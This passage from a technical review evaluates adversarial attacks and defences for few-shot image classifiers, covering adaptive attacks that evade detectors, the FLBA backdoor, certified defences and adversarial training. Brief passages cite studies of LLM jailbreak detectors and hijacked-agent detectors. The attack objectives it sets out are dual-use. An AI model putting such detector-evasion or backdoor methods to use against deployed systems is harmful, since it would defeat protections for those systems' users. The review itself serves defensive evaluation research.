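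The largest encoder in Tan and colleagues' experiments was a ResNet-12, but many services now use much larger public encoders such as CLIP and DINOv2. These encoders' features may react differently to filtering, in clean images as well as perturbed ones. More recent detectors have not been tested on such encoders either. Yun and colleagues tested theirs on several convolutional networks and one vision transformer, all trained on labelled images, and say they have not validated it on encoders trained like DINO.

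### Attackers who know the detector

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that the attacker designs after the defence is completely specified, using full knowledge of how it works. Tan and colleagues didn't test an adaptive attack. They designed their attacks only to make the classifier fail, so the results show how well the detector works against attackers who don't try to evade it.

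In 2017, Carlini and Wagner examined ten detectors for ordinary classifiers and evaded all of them. One defence they tested, which blurred each image by averaging 3 × 3 blocks of pixels, closely resembles a filter. It undid 80% of the weakest perturbations from an attacker who didn't know about it. But blurring is equivalent to adding a layer to the network, so they attacked the network with that layer included, and the perturbations succeeded without becoming larger on average. The most resistant of the ten detectors switched off parts of the network at random and checked whether the answer stayed the same. Evading it on CIFAR-10 took perturbations about five times as large, which were still invisible.

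Researchers then began to test their own defences with adaptive attacks, but these attacks were often weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defences, nearly all of which had been tested this way, and got around every one. Two of these defences were detectors that, like Tan and colleagues' method, look at how the classifier's output changes when the input changes.

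One detector added random noise to an image and checked whether the classifier's scores stayed stable. Its developers reported that it caught 71% of attacks at ε = 8. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that it relied on peculiarities of particular attacks. PGD makes the classifier unusually confident, while the Carlini-Wagner attack leaves images unusually close to the decision boundary. They therefore perturbed each image until its scores matched those of an ordinary photograph from another class. With a single source of noise, the detection rate fell to 17%. When they also made the perturbation withstand the noise, the rate fell to 0%.

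The second detector accepted an image only if it kept its label under noise and was easy to perturb into another class. Tramèr and colleagues first computed a perturbation that made the classifier very confident, then gradually reduced it until the image passed both checks. The attack lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%, and the detector flagged none of the perturbed images.

Theory also gives a reason to doubt very strong detection results. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proved that a detector that works against every perturbation up to ε can be turned into a classifier that resists every perturbation up to ε/2. Given an image that the detector rejects, the new classifier searches all images within ε/2 for one that the detector accepts, and copies its label. The clean original lies within that range, so the search always finds an accepted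 image. That image is within ε of the original, so the detector must have labelled it correctly. The search would take far too long in practice, but Tramèr used the proof to check 14 published detectors and found that the results for 12 of them implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time.

The proof works for any measure of distance, so it should also cover support sets if we treat the support set and the query image as one input and allow changes only to the support images. Suppose the autoencoder caught 98% of all possible attacks on CAN at ε = 12, with 1% false alarms. CAN misclassifies 21% of clean query images on miniImageNet, so accuracy would be at least 76% after subtracting all three kinds of error. The proof would then imply that there is a few-shot classifier, though possibly a slow one, that keeps 76% accuracy against every support attack at ε = 6. Tan and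 colleagues found ordinary CAN nearly as vulnerable at ε = 6 as at ε = 12. The high AUROCs much more likely hold only for the attacks they tried.

Recent detectors still do much worse when the attacker knows about them. Yun and colleagues' detector, which checks whether an image's features change consistently from layer to layer, had an AUROC of 0.9999 against AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. They then ran a PGD attack at ε = 8 that tried both to fool the classifier and to lower the detection score. At a 5% false alarm rate, the classifier and detector together withstood this attack on only 21% to 23% of the images the classifier had originally got right. The figure was about 93% when the classifier was adversarially trained, although Yun and colleagues say stronger attacks on the detector remain to be tried.

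Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, trained a detector on attacks that targeted it. A second network learns to label images that fool the main classifier, and the detector flags an image when the second network gives a low probability to the main classifier's answer. Against attackers who knew about both networks and had a budget of ε = 8, the detector had an AUROC of about 0.79 to 0.81 on three datasets. With a threshold set for about 5% false alarms, 51% to 58% of successful attacks got past it. It did much better than the older detectors in the same comparison. But a Carlini-Wagner-style attack, which limits the perturbation's Euclidean length instead of the change to each pixel, got past it about 95% of the time on two of the datasets and 38% on the third.

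Matching the features of ordinary photographs would be a good first attack on Tan and colleagues' detector. To attack the kingfisher images $x_1$ to $x_5$, the tester picks five clean photographs $z_1$ to $z_5$ of a species whose features are far from those of kingfishers, and minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{5} \Big( \lVert f(x_i + \delta_i) - f(z_i) \rVert^2 + \lVert f(r(x_i + \delta_i)) - f(z_i) \rVert^2 \Big)$$

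within the usual budget. The first term moves the class mean to the wrong place, and the second keeps it there after filtering. Because each image imitates a different photograph, the five also vary as much as clean images do, so neither their agreement nor an unusually low U would give them away. The random choice of held-out image offers no protection, because the attack prepares all five images for either role.

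How the tester computes the gradient depends on the filter. The autoencoder is a neural network, so its gradient is available directly. Bit reduction has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so testers usually apply the filter when computing the features but ignore it when computing the gradient. Noise and total variation are random, so the tester should average the gradient over many draws at each step. Tramèr and colleagues treat it as a warning sign when an adaptive attack does hardly any better than an ordinary one. A tester who sees this here should look for a fault in the attack before concluding that the detector is robust.

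## Judging a detector by the harm of the attacks it misses

A detector that misses some attacks can still protect a classifier if the missed attacks do little damage. Tan and colleagues rely on this idea to defend their detector's weaker results when only one support image is perturbed. Their argument has four steps:

1. When the attacker perturbs one support image instead of five, the detector's AUROC falls slightly.
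2. The attack's success in new tasks falls by more.
3. Attacks on two, three or four images give results between these two ends.
4. The attacks that the detector is most likely to miss therefore do little harm, and the one-image result is in effect Tan and colleagues' "lower bound" on detection performance.

### What "lower bound" can mean

An attacker has to perturb at least one image, so if detection improves with every further perturbed image, a single perturbed image is the hardest case for the detector. This holds at most for the conditions tested, which were one classifier (CAN), one filter (the autoencoder) and two attacks at their strongest settings. A single image perturbed with ε = 3 would probably be harder to detect, but Tan and colleagues didn't try it.

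The one-image result isn't a guarantee against other attacks. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017), which studies filters that remove suspicious training data, sets the standard for such a guarantee, which is a limit on the highest test loss that any choice of poisoned data can cause. Testing one attack instead gives an upper limit on how well a detector performs against the worst possible attack. If its AUROC against the tested attack is 0.95, its AUROC against the worst one is 0.95 or lower.

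### Expected harm

The argument compares a fall in AUROC with a fall in attack success, which are in different units. Suppose the AUROC falls from 0.999 with five perturbed images to 0.95 with one. If the scores of clean and perturbed sets follow bell curves of equal width, the share of attacks missed at a 1% false alarm rate rises from 2% to 50%. The damage per attack would have to fall 25-fold to keep the total damage from missed attacks the same.

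A better measure multiplies the two quantities that matter to the user:

$$H = (1 - \mathrm{TPR}_\alpha)\,(e_{\text{attacked}} - e_{\text{clean}}).$$

Here $\mathrm{TPR}_\alpha$ is the share of attacks that the detector catches at a false alarm rate of α, and *e* is the error rate on query images of the attacked class. The formula assumes that a flagged support set does no harm because the user replaces it.

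All the numbers in this table are assumed. They show how the results for three-image attacks could vary while the results for one and five images stay the same.

| Perturbed images | Attacks missed | Rise in error | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 50% | 5 points | 2.5 points |
| Three, if detection improves quickly | 5% | 40 points | 2.0 points |
| Three, if both figures lie halfway | 26% | 40 points | 10.4 points |
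| Three, if damage grows faster than detection | 30% | 60 points | 18.0 points |
| Five | 2% | 75 points | 1.5 points |

The argument holds if detection improves quickly, because one-image attacks are the hardest to catch and no attack in the table has an expected harm above 2.5 points. If damage grows faster, however, three-image attacks have about seven times the expected harm of one-image attacks.

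The halfway row is a problem for Tan and colleagues' argument because it follows from their own assumption that intermediate results interpolate. If one figure falls steadily while the other rises steadily, and each changes more than twofold, their product peaks between the two ends. Their argument therefore holds only if detection improves faster than interpolation suggests.

Multiplying the averages also assumes that the detector is equally likely to miss harmful and harmless sets. Suppose 10 of 100 one-image attacks each raise the error by 50 points and the rest do nothing, so the average rise is 5 points. A detector that misses half the sets could catch or miss all ten harmful ones, so the true expected harm could be anywhere from 0 to 5 points. A tester should therefore record the rise in error for each perturbed set, count it as zero if the detector flags the set, and average over all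 the sets.

### How quickly detection could improve

For a prototypical network, a simple model gives the argument some support. Suppose every perturbed image's features move the same distance *D* to the same place, the clean images' features all coincide, and the filter returns each perturbed image exactly to its original position. The score then depends only on how many images are perturbed and which one the detector holds out:

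| Perturbed images | Shift of the class mean | Score, perturbed image held out | Score, clean image held out | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2*D* | 0 | 0.06*D*² | 0.05*D*² |
| 2 | 0.4*D* | 0.44*D*² | 0.25*D*² | 0.33*D*² |
| 3 | 0.6*D* | 0.75*D*² | 0.56*D*² | 0.68*D*² |
| 4 | 0.8*D* | 0.94*D*² | 1.00*D*² | 0.95*D*² |
| 5 | 1.0*D* | 1.00*D*² | – | 1.00*D*² |

Perturbing two images instead of one doubles the shift of the class mean but raises the average score more than sixfold. With a threshold of 0.1*D*², the detector would miss every one-image attack and catch all the others, which is roughly what the argument requires.

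A weaker attack makes *D* smaller but doesn't change the threshold, which is set from clean sets. If the threshold is equivalent to 0.3*D*², the detector misses a two-image attack whenever it holds out a clean image, which happens three times in five. Two attacked images can do almost no harm or ruin the whole class, depending on how far the attack can move each image's encoding. The model also leaves out the natural spread of clean images, and it doesn't apply directly to CAN.

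### Why AUROC cannot give the share of attacks missed

AUROC averages over every threshold, including many with false alarm rates that no user would accept. Two detectors with the same AUROC can therefore miss very different shares of attacks at the same false alarm rate. A detector that is perfect in four splits out of five and guesses at random in the fifth has an AUROC of 0.9, and at a 1% false alarm rate it misses about 20% of attacks. A detector whose scores follow two bell curves of equal width, one for clean inputs and one for attacks, can also have an AUROC of 0.9, but it misses about 70% of attacks at that false alarm rate.

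*A Practical Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that a detector with an AUROC of 0.89 still caught less than 20% of machine-written text on one task at a 1% false alarm rate. In a footnote to the earlier version of their work, Tan and colleagues suggest choosing the threshold for a set false alarm rate, such as 5%, but they don't do this in either version.

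The false alarm rate can also change after the defender sets the threshold. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (*Beyond AUROC*, 2026) tested detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a language model's safety training. They set thresholds for 5% false alarms on a curated set of harmless instructions. On harmless prompts from real users, one detector's false alarm rate was between 12% and 27%, depending on the language model. Setting the threshold on real users' prompts controlled false alarms better, but it also revealed that detectors mostly missed some kinds of attack, sometimes despite a high AUROC.

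Tehabsim and colleagues recommend reporting the actual false alarm rate on realistic data and the share of each kind of attack caught at a low false alarm rate. For support sets, a tester should report that share separately for each attack method, budget and number of perturbed images. The clean sets used to check the false alarm rate should come from classes not used to set the threshold.

### When attacks are rare

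The acceptable false alarm rate depends on how common attacks are. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, revisits an argument that Stefan Axelsson made about computer intrusions in 2000: when attacks are rare, even a small false alarm rate can produce more false alarms than true ones. If a share π of the inputs are attacks, the share of alarms that are genuine, called precision, is

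$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi\,\mathrm{TPR}}{\pi\,\mathrm{TPR} + (1-\pi)\,\mathrm{FPR}},$$

where FPR is the false alarm rate.

Suppose a service checks 10,000 five-way tasks, and attackers have perturbed one class in each of 1% of them. That makes 100 attacked classes and 49,900 clean ones. The table is based on an assumed false alarm rate of 1% per class.

| Attacked tasks | Attacks caught | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
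|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 98% | 98 | 499 | 16% |
| 100 | 50% | 50 | 499 | 9% |
| 10 | 98% | 10 | 500 | 2% |

For half the alarms in the first row to be genuine, the service would need a false alarm rate of about 0.2% per class, and at least 499 clean support sets to set the threshold. If scores are normally distributed and the AUROC is 0.942, the autoencoder's lowest, this stricter threshold would raise the share of attacks missed from 54% to 74%. Expected harm per attack therefore rises when attacks are rare, because the defender can tolerate fewer false alarms.

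Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, measured how well detectors that read the records of AI agents' actions perform when attacks are rare. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879, but when 2% of sessions were attacks, it raised 12.2 false alarms for every true one, a precision of 7.6%. Changing only the mix of harmless sessions moved the precision between 3.9% and 11.7%. In the eleven earlier evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues examined, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test data, and none varied that share.

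*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends reporting precision alongside the share of attacks caught, and computing the area under the ROC curve only up to a tolerable false alarm rate. Precision depends on how common attacks are, and nobody knows how often people perturb support sets, so a tester should give precision for several attack rates.

False alarms matter less to someone who sets up a single classifier than to a service that checks thousands of support sets a day. If the detector flags the birdwatcher's clean support set, she can take new photographs, but the service can't respond so easily.

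### When a few perturbed images do great harm

The claim that one perturbed image in five does little harm is based only on tests of CAN. Oldewage and colleagues perturbed one image in five in every class and raised Simple CNAPS's error on CIFAR-100 by 46 percentage points. If a detector missed half of these attacks, the expected harm would be 23 points.

Tan and colleagues could reply that CAN's encoder stays fixed, whereas in Simple CNAPS a perturbed image can change the features of every other image. An attack on every class also gives the detector several chances to detect it. If the detector missed each attacked class half the time, and the misses were independent, it would miss all five classes in a 5-way task only 3% of the time. But no one has run the detector on Simple CNAPS, so its detection rate there and the benefit of the extra chances are unknown.

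Another difficulty is that Tan and colleagues' attacks didn't try to evade the detector. An attacker who did would look for the most harmful attack that stays below the threshold τ:

$$\max_{\delta}\; L(\delta) - \lambda\,\max\big(0,\; U(\delta) - \tau\big).$$

*L* is the loss on query images, *U* is the detection score and λ is the penalty for exceeding the threshold. The attacker can also choose how many images to perturb and how strongly. Reducing the perturbation budget ε is especially promising for the attacker, because attacks on fixed support images worked about as well at ε = 3 as at ε = 12. An attack with a smaller budget could be harder to detect but almost as harmful, although the autoencoder still detected attacks well at ε = 3.

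The best support for the argument is that evading the detector may force the attacker to do less harm. If attacks that stay below the threshold can raise the error by only a few points, the detector is useful even when it catches none of them. A tester can check this by running the attack above for several values of λ and reporting the largest expected harm.

### Hidden triggers

Error over a whole class can also be the wrong measure of harm. An attacker who wants one particular photograph misclassified, as in feature collision, can succeed while accuracy hardly changes. A backdoor attack leaves the classifier working normally until a query image contains a trigger, which is a pattern chosen by the attacker.

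Liu, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Does Few-Shot Learning Suffer from Backdoor Attacks?*, first tried existing backdoor attacks on few-shot classifiers. Most worked poorly because the classifier, with so few examples, learned either the ordinary classes or the trigger, but not both. Many were also easy to spot, because a wrong label or a repeated pattern stands out among 25 images.

Their own attack, FLBA, keeps the trigger out of the support set. For example, an attacker might want the classifier to label any photograph containing the trigger as a kingfisher.

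1. The attacker computes a 16 × 16 pixel patch that moves an image's features as far as possible from their original position.
2. They perturb the kingfisher support images so that their features move towards those of the same images with the patch.
3. They perturb the images of the other classes so that their features move away from those of the same images with the patch.
4. The user builds a classifier from these correctly labelled images. The attacker later pastes the patch onto a query image.

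Writing $x \oplus t$ for image *x* with patch *t* pasted on, and *d* for cosine distance, the perturbation for a kingfisher image minimises

$$d\big(f(x+\delta),\, f(x \oplus t)\big) + \lambda_1\, d\big(f(x+\delta),\, f(x)\big)$$

with ε = 8. The second term keeps the image's features near their original position, so that the classifier still recognises ordinary kingfishers. For the other classes, the attack maximises the first distance minus λ₂ times the second.

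Liu and colleagues tested FLBA on 5-way 5-shot tasks from miniImageNet. The last column gives the share of patched query images that the classifier assigned to the attacker's chosen class. Without an attack, this share was 17% to 19%.

| Learner | Accuracy before attack | Accuracy on ordinary images after attack | Patched images put in the chosen class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline++ | 71.4% | 65.5% | 89.1% |
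| MAML | 65.2% | 63.6% | 81.2% |
| Prototypical network | 69.9% | 61.6% | 60.1% |

The attack lowers ordinary accuracy by only 2 to 8 points, but it raises the share of patched images classified as the attacker's chosen class by 43 to 70 points. For this kind of attack, a tester should use the second figure as the damage in the expected-harm formula.

FLBA also reached 77.1% in 1-shot tasks, where Tan and colleagues' detector can't run. In 5-shot tasks on Baseline++, perturbing only the chosen class gave a success rate of 54.0%, and perturbing only the other classes gave 73.8%. Anyone repeating the experiments should check the settings, because Liu and colleagues say they initially set both λ₁ and λ₂ to 1.5, but their appendix lists the 89.1% result under λ₁ = 2 and reports 92.7% when both are 1.5.

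They tried three kinds of defence:

- **Further training on clean images.** After ten rounds, the attack still succeeded more than 80% of the time when the clean images came from the original support set, and 77.5% when they came from another dataset.
- **Changes to brightness, contrast, saturation and hue.** The success rate fell by about one percentage point at most, from 92.7%.
- **Neural Cleanse.** This method searches for patterns that push a classifier towards one class, and flags a classifier whose anomaly index exceeds 2. FLBA's index was 0.67, compared with 4.64 for BadNet, an older attack that pastes a visible patch onto support images.

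None of these defences resembles the autoencoder or the median filter, which alter the fine detail in an image. Colour changes leave most of that detail intact. FLBA also perturbs all 25 images, at a budget between two at which Tan and colleagues' detector worked well. The detector might therefore catch FLBA in 5-shot tasks, but the term that keeps features near their original position could leave the filter with little to undo.

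FLBA's attacker also needs access to the support set and the query images. Someone who can alter a query image could often attack it directly, without a backdoor. The backdoor's advantage is that one patch works on any image with no further computation. The patch covers almost 4% of an 84 × 84 image, so a person may notice it. A smaller 6 × 6 patch succeeded only 36.6% of the time.

### Whether weak transfer protects the defender

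A support set perturbed to attack one encoder often does less damage to another. The argument about one-image attacks seems to apply here too, since an attack that barely changes the target encoder's features may escape the detector but does little harm to the user.

An attack that transfers weakly can still do more expected harm than a stronger attack if the detector misses it more often. With half the support images perturbed, Oldewage and colleagues' joint attack raised the error on an unfamiliar encoder by 11 percentage points. If a detector missed every such attack, the expected harm would be 11 points, compared with 1.5 points for a white-box attack that raises the error by 75 points but escapes detection only 2% of the time. This comparison is hypothetical because nobody has reported how well Tan and colleagues' detector works on transferred perturbations.

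The defender also needs to consider how likely the attacker is to have the right encoder. If that probability is *p*, the expected harm is

$$H = p\,H_{\text{same encoder}} + (1-p)\,H_{\text{other encoder}}.$$

If the expected harm is 10 points on the same encoder and 1 point on another, the total is 1.9 points when *p* = 0.1 and 10 points when *p* = 1.

Oldewage and colleagues conclude that their joint attack can't be used in real life because it transfers poorly and attackers rarely have access to the target's internal workings. That is reasonable for a private encoder but not for a public one, so Wang and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the encoder's weights, the clean support images and the classification method.

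In FLBA, the attack's success depended heavily on which encoders were used to compute the perturbations. When Liu and colleagues computed them on one small encoder and tested them on another, the success rate averaged about 20%, no better than without an attack. Combining perturbations from several encoders raised it above 40%. When they computed the attack directly on public CLIP encoders, it succeeded between 81.8% and 99.9% of the time, and the classifiers still got 87% to 96% of ordinary images right. For a service that uses such an encoder unchanged, a tester should set *p* to 1 and give no credit for weak transfer.

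## Choosing defences that do not depend on detection

A defender can also accept that some images may be perturbed and limit the damage they do. For support images, this means replacing the class mean, which a single image can shift a long way, with a measure that a few images can't shift far. For query images, it means training an encoder whose features change less under perturbation.

### How FCert limits the influence of a few images

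Wang and colleagues designed the defence FCert for classifiers built on public encoders. It changes only the comparison rule and handles each query image as follows.

1. For each class, measure the distance from the query image's features to the features of each of the N support images.
2. Sort the N distances, and discard the M smallest and the M largest.
3. Average the distances that remain.
4. Choose the class with the smallest average.

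M must be less than N/2. Wang and colleagues found that the largest allowed value gave the strongest guarantees without reducing accuracy on clean images. In a 5-shot task, that value is 2, so only the middle distance counts.

Suppose the birdwatcher submits a photograph of a kingfisher, and herons are the closest rival.

| Class | Sorted distances | Result, clean | Worst result, one image altered | Worst result, two altered |
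|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kingfisher | 4, 5, 6, 7, 9 | 6 | 7 | 9 |
| Heron | 8, 11, 12, 13, 15 | 12 | 11 | 8 |

If an attacker alters two of the five kingfisher images, three clean ones remain. Three of the five new distances are at or below the middle one, and at most two of those come from altered images, so at least one clean distance is no larger than the middle one. By the same argument, at least one clean distance is no smaller. The middle distance therefore stays between 4 and 9, however far the altered images move. An attacker who alters three images can push it anywhere.

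The attacker's best strategy is to make the smallest distances of the correct class large and the largest distances of a rival class small. Each altered image shifts the group of remaining distances by one place. With *T* altered images in a class, where *T* is at most M, the result lies between

$$\underline{R}(T) = \frac{1}{N-2M}\sum_{i=M+1-T}^{N-M-T} d_i \quad\text{and}\quad \overline{R}(T) = \frac{1}{N-2M}\sum_{i=M+1+T}^{N-M+T} d_i,$$

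where $d_1 \le \dots \le d_N$ are the clean distances. The answer can't change while the upper limit for the chosen class is below the lower limit for every other class. The largest *T* for which this holds is the certified poisoning size, and it is different for each query image.

In the example, the answer is safe if the attacker alters one image in every class, because 7 is less than 11, but not if the attacker alters two in every class, because 9 is more than 8. If the attacker can alter only two images in total, the answer is safe however they are divided between the classes, because 9 is less than 12, 7 is less than 11 and 6 is less than 8. The certified size is therefore one image per class or two in total, and a reader comparing papers has to check whether each paper counts images per class or in total. A wider gap between the classes raises the certified size, up to the limit of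 M.

Wang and colleagues prove that no larger guarantee is possible without further assumptions. The attack in their proof uses only ordinary images, replacing some support images with copies of others from the same class. Two extra copies of the farthest kingfisher image and two of the nearest heron image would be enough here. An attacker limited to slight perturbations may do less damage, so the true accuracy can be higher than the guaranteed accuracy.

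The guarantee is useful even when the only support set available may have been perturbed. If no change to two images can alter the answer, then undoing an attacker's changes to two images can't alter it either. The answer is therefore the same as the clean set would have given, though it may be wrong.

### Certified accuracy with public encoders

Certified accuracy is the share of query images that the classifier gets right and whose certified poisoning size is at least *T*. It is a lower bound on accuracy under any attack that alters *T* support images.

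Wang and colleagues tested FCert with CLIP and DINOv2 on CUB, CIFAR-FS and tieredImageNet, a set of ImageNet photographs in 608 classes. On clean support sets, FCert was about as accurate as a prototypical network or a linear classifier. With altered images, the minimum accuracy FCert guaranteed was higher than the accuracy of those two classifiers under one particular attack. The ranking was the same for both encoders, but Wang and colleagues plot the certified accuracies without giving exact values. Each 5-way result comes from only 100 query images, so it could be off by up to 10 percentage points.

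*Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* reports results for FCert with CLIP alongside those for its own method, LeFCert. The tasks are 5-way 10-shot, and *T* is the number of altered images across all classes.

| Dataset | Method | Clean | *T* = 1 | *T* = 3 | *T* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | FCert | 96% | 88% | 66% | 0% |
| CUB | LeFCert | 96% | 94% | 84% | 0% |
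| CIFAR-FS | FCert | 88% | 84% | 72% | 0% |
| CIFAR-FS | LeFCert | 98% | 98% | 96% | 0% |
| tieredImageNet | FCert | 92% | 88% | 70% | 0% |
| tieredImageNet | LeFCert | 98% | 96% | 92% | 0% |

Every figure drops to zero at *T* = 5 because the attacker could put all five altered images in one class, and with ten images per class both methods discard at most four from each end.

These results come from only 50 query images per dataset, so small differences mean little. The results don't fully support Wang and colleagues' finding that FCert always beats older certified defences. One older defence, DPA, splits the support set into groups, builds a classifier from each and takes a vote. On CUB it reached 92% at *T* = 1, ahead of FCert, and matched FCert's 66% at *T* = 3.

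### What the class names add

LeFCert also uses CLIP's text encoder. From a phrase such as "a photo of a kingfisher" it computes a feature vector *t*, which an attacker can't change by altering support images. Each class gets the score

$$R = \sum_{i=M+1}^{N-M} d_i + \lambda\, \bar{s}\; \mathrm{dist}\big(f(q),\, t\big),$$

and the lowest score wins. The first term is FCert's. In the second, $\bar{s}$ is the average distance from the class's support images to *t*, after discarding the same number of extremes, so a few altered images can't move it far either.

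In the paper, $\bar{s}$ is meant to give the text more weight when the support images lie close to it. But $\bar{s}$ is a distance, so in the formula tested, the text gets more weight as the images move away from it.

The text may also affect the classification more than the images do, since λ is 25. Suppose the two remaining image distances are 0.25 each for the right class and 0.45 each for a wrong one, the distances from the query image to the text are 0.70 and 0.80, and $\bar{s}$ is 0.75 for both. The images then separate the classes by 0.4, and the text separates them by 1.9. A classifier that used only the class names would be immune to support attacks, because it would have no support images to perturb. The paper doesn't include one in its comparison, so it doesn't show how much of LeFCert's advantage comes from relying less on the support set.

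Two variants change the assumptions about the attacker. The first, LeFCert-C, assumes the attacker must use the same perturbed support set for all later query images, and so can't choose the best images to alter for each query separately. On tieredImageNet at *T* = 4, this raised certified accuracy from 71% to 85%, compared with 49% for FCert. All three figures come from a single task with 500 query images, so they may not hold for other classes.

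LeFCert-LD assumes that the attacker can change each image only slightly. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, cleans them with an image generator and averages their features, which limits how far a small change can move the result. On tieredImageNet it kept 48% certified accuracy at *T* = 7, where FCert and the basic LeFCert had none. But the guarantee covers only changes with a Euclidean length of up to 0.1. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing every value in a 224 × 224 image by 3 out of 255 gives a length of about 4.6. This is far above the limit, so the guarantee doesn't cover even the weakest PGD attack that Tan and colleagues tried. LeFCert-LD also took about an hour to process ten tasks, while LeFCert took 5.5 seconds.

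### Where the guarantees stop

FCert's guarantee doesn't depend on how the attacker computed the perturbations. It holds equally for a white-box attack, a perturbation that transfers perfectly from a surrogate, and images the attacker has replaced with others. A defender who uses FCert therefore doesn't have to estimate how likely the attacker is to have the right encoder.

FCert fails when most images of a class are perturbed. Wang and colleagues attacked it on 15-way 15-shot tasks from CUB, with M set to 5. Accuracy was 98.0% on clean sets and 94.0% with four altered images in every class, but it fell to 53.6% with six and 0% with eight. The guarantee therefore does not cover Tan and colleagues' main attack, which perturbs all five images of one class, or any attack on a 1-shot or 2-shot task, where M has to be zero.

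The filtering detector has the opposite strengths, since it works best when all five support images are perturbed and worst when only one is. Using both defences would cover more attacks than either alone, although an attacker who perturbs three or four of the five images could still evade both. Taking each support image from a different source makes it harder for an attacker to perturb that many.

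FCert also assumes that the encoder comes from a trusted provider and that the query image is clean. The calculation could be extended to perturbed queries if the encoder had a limit on how far a perturbation can move an image's features. If a query's features can move by at most *s*, each Euclidean distance changes by at most *s*, so the gap between the two classes must be more than 2*s* to guarantee the same answer. In the example with one altered image per class, the gap is 11 − 7 = 4, so the answer would stay the same for any movement of less than 2 units. Ordinary encoders have no limit small enough to be useful.

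### Training on perturbed queries

Query attacks can reduce an undefended few-shot classifier's accuracy to zero. In *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Learning*, Goldblum, Fowl and Goldstein (2019) attacked three kinds of classifier, including prototypical networks, with 20 steps of PGD at ε = 8. On 5-way 5-shot miniImageNet tasks, the attack reduced accuracy from between 70% and 78% to 0.00% for all three.

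Their defence, adversarial querying, adapts adversarial training to few-shot tasks. In each round, the trainer does the following.

1. Draw a task and build a classifier from its clean support images.
2. Use PGD to perturb the query images against that classifier.
3. Adjust the encoder's weights to reduce the loss on the perturbed queries.

In symbols, with θ for the weights,

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{S,(q,y)} \Big[ \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(h_\theta(S,\, q+\delta),\, y\big) \Big].$$

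With *n* steps of PGD per round, training takes *n* + 1 times as many gradient steps as usual.

On miniImageNet, adversarial querying raised the robust accuracy (accuracy on perturbed queries) of R2D2, the classifier that solves for its last layer by formula, from 0% to 31.5%, but lowered its clean accuracy from 73.0% to 57.9%. Chance is 20%, so the gain in robustness is modest. In 1-shot tasks, the prototypical network's robust accuracy was 17.7%, which is below chance.

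Defences that need less computation did even worse. Goldblum and colleagues tried leaving the encoder undefended and doing adversarial training only on the support images of each new task. MAML, which can adjust all its weights, reached a robust accuracy of 1.55% this way. Two methods that clean up the query image before classification also gave much less protection than adversarial querying. The robustness has to be in the encoder, and changing the encoder for each task weakens that robustness. Letting MAML adjust only its last layer raised clean accuracy from 33.5% to 40.1% and robust accuracy from 23.1% to 25.2%.

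### Training against support attacks

Goldblum and colleagues also tried perturbing the support images during training. For MAML on miniImageNet, this lowered clean accuracy from 33.5% to 30.0% and left robust accuracy about the same, so they recommend perturbing only the queries. But they measured robustness only on perturbed queries, so their result doesn't show whether this training would help against attacks on the support images.

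In their 2021 paper on support attacks, Oldewage and colleagues proposed a form of adversarial training that they report significantly improves robustness to both support and query attacks. Unlike FCert, it gives no guarantee, so a tester should check it with an adaptive attack. It could still help where FCert can't, when an attacker perturbs all five images of a class. If the training keeps perturbations from moving each image's features far, the class mean can't move far either.

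### Later methods and their accuracy

In *Improving Adversarially Robust Few-shot Image Classification with Generalizable Representations* (2022), Dong, Wang and colleagues trained the encoder as an ordinary classifier of all 64 training classes, using perturbed images, instead of training it on few-shot tasks. They then built prototypes from its features. They also gave more weight to the most damaging perturbations, trained a second classifier to tell clean features from perturbed ones, and added a small network that moves perturbed features back towards clean ones.

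*Adversarially Robust Few-shot Learning via Parameter Co-distillation* (Dong, Koniusz and colleagues, 2024) presents RESISTANCE, which combines the two approaches. It trains one copy of the encoder on few-shot tasks and another on all the training classes, both with perturbed images. It keeps a running average of the two copies' weights and, later in training, regularly copies that average back into both.

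The 2024 paper compares the methods on 5-way 5-shot tasks, with a ResNet-12 encoder and ε = 8. AutoAttack is the stronger test.

| Method | miniImageNet: clean | PGD | AutoAttack | CIFAR-FS: clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial querying | 64.5% | 30.8% | 25.7% | 65.8% | 44.0% | 41.6% |
| Dong, Wang and colleagues | 64.6% | 50.7% | 47.6% | 67.0% | 52.7% | 50.9% |
| RESISTANCE | 68.8% | 53.8% | 50.5% | 74.8% | 61.6% | 58.8% |

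Robust accuracy under AutoAttack roughly doubled on miniImageNet between the first method and the last, and clean accuracy rose too. On both datasets, RESISTANCE's clean accuracy is still about 9 points below that of the best undefended classifier in Goldblum and colleagues' tests.

Results conflict on whether training on few-shot tasks helps. Goldblum and colleagues found that in 5-shot tasks it beat ordinary adversarial training for every classifier they tried. In the 2022 paper, ordinary adversarial training without any of the additions reached 47.4% under PGD, compared with 30.8% for adversarial querying. Goldblum and colleagues say they didn't search for the best training settings, which may explain part of the difference.

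RESISTANCE's advantage doesn't come simply from training two networks. On CIFAR-FS, a single larger network trained on all the classes had more weights than the two copies together, but reached only 53.6% under AutoAttack.

Robustness depends on the perturbation budget and the kind of image. On miniImageNet, RESISTANCE's accuracy under AutoAttack was 58.6% at ε = 4 and 44.1% at ε = 12. With an encoder trained on CIFAR-FS instead, accuracy was 35.0% at ε = 8. Training with multi-step perturbations took 16.9 hours. A single-step version took 5.3 hours and did almost as well, with 68.4% clean and 50.4% robust accuracy.

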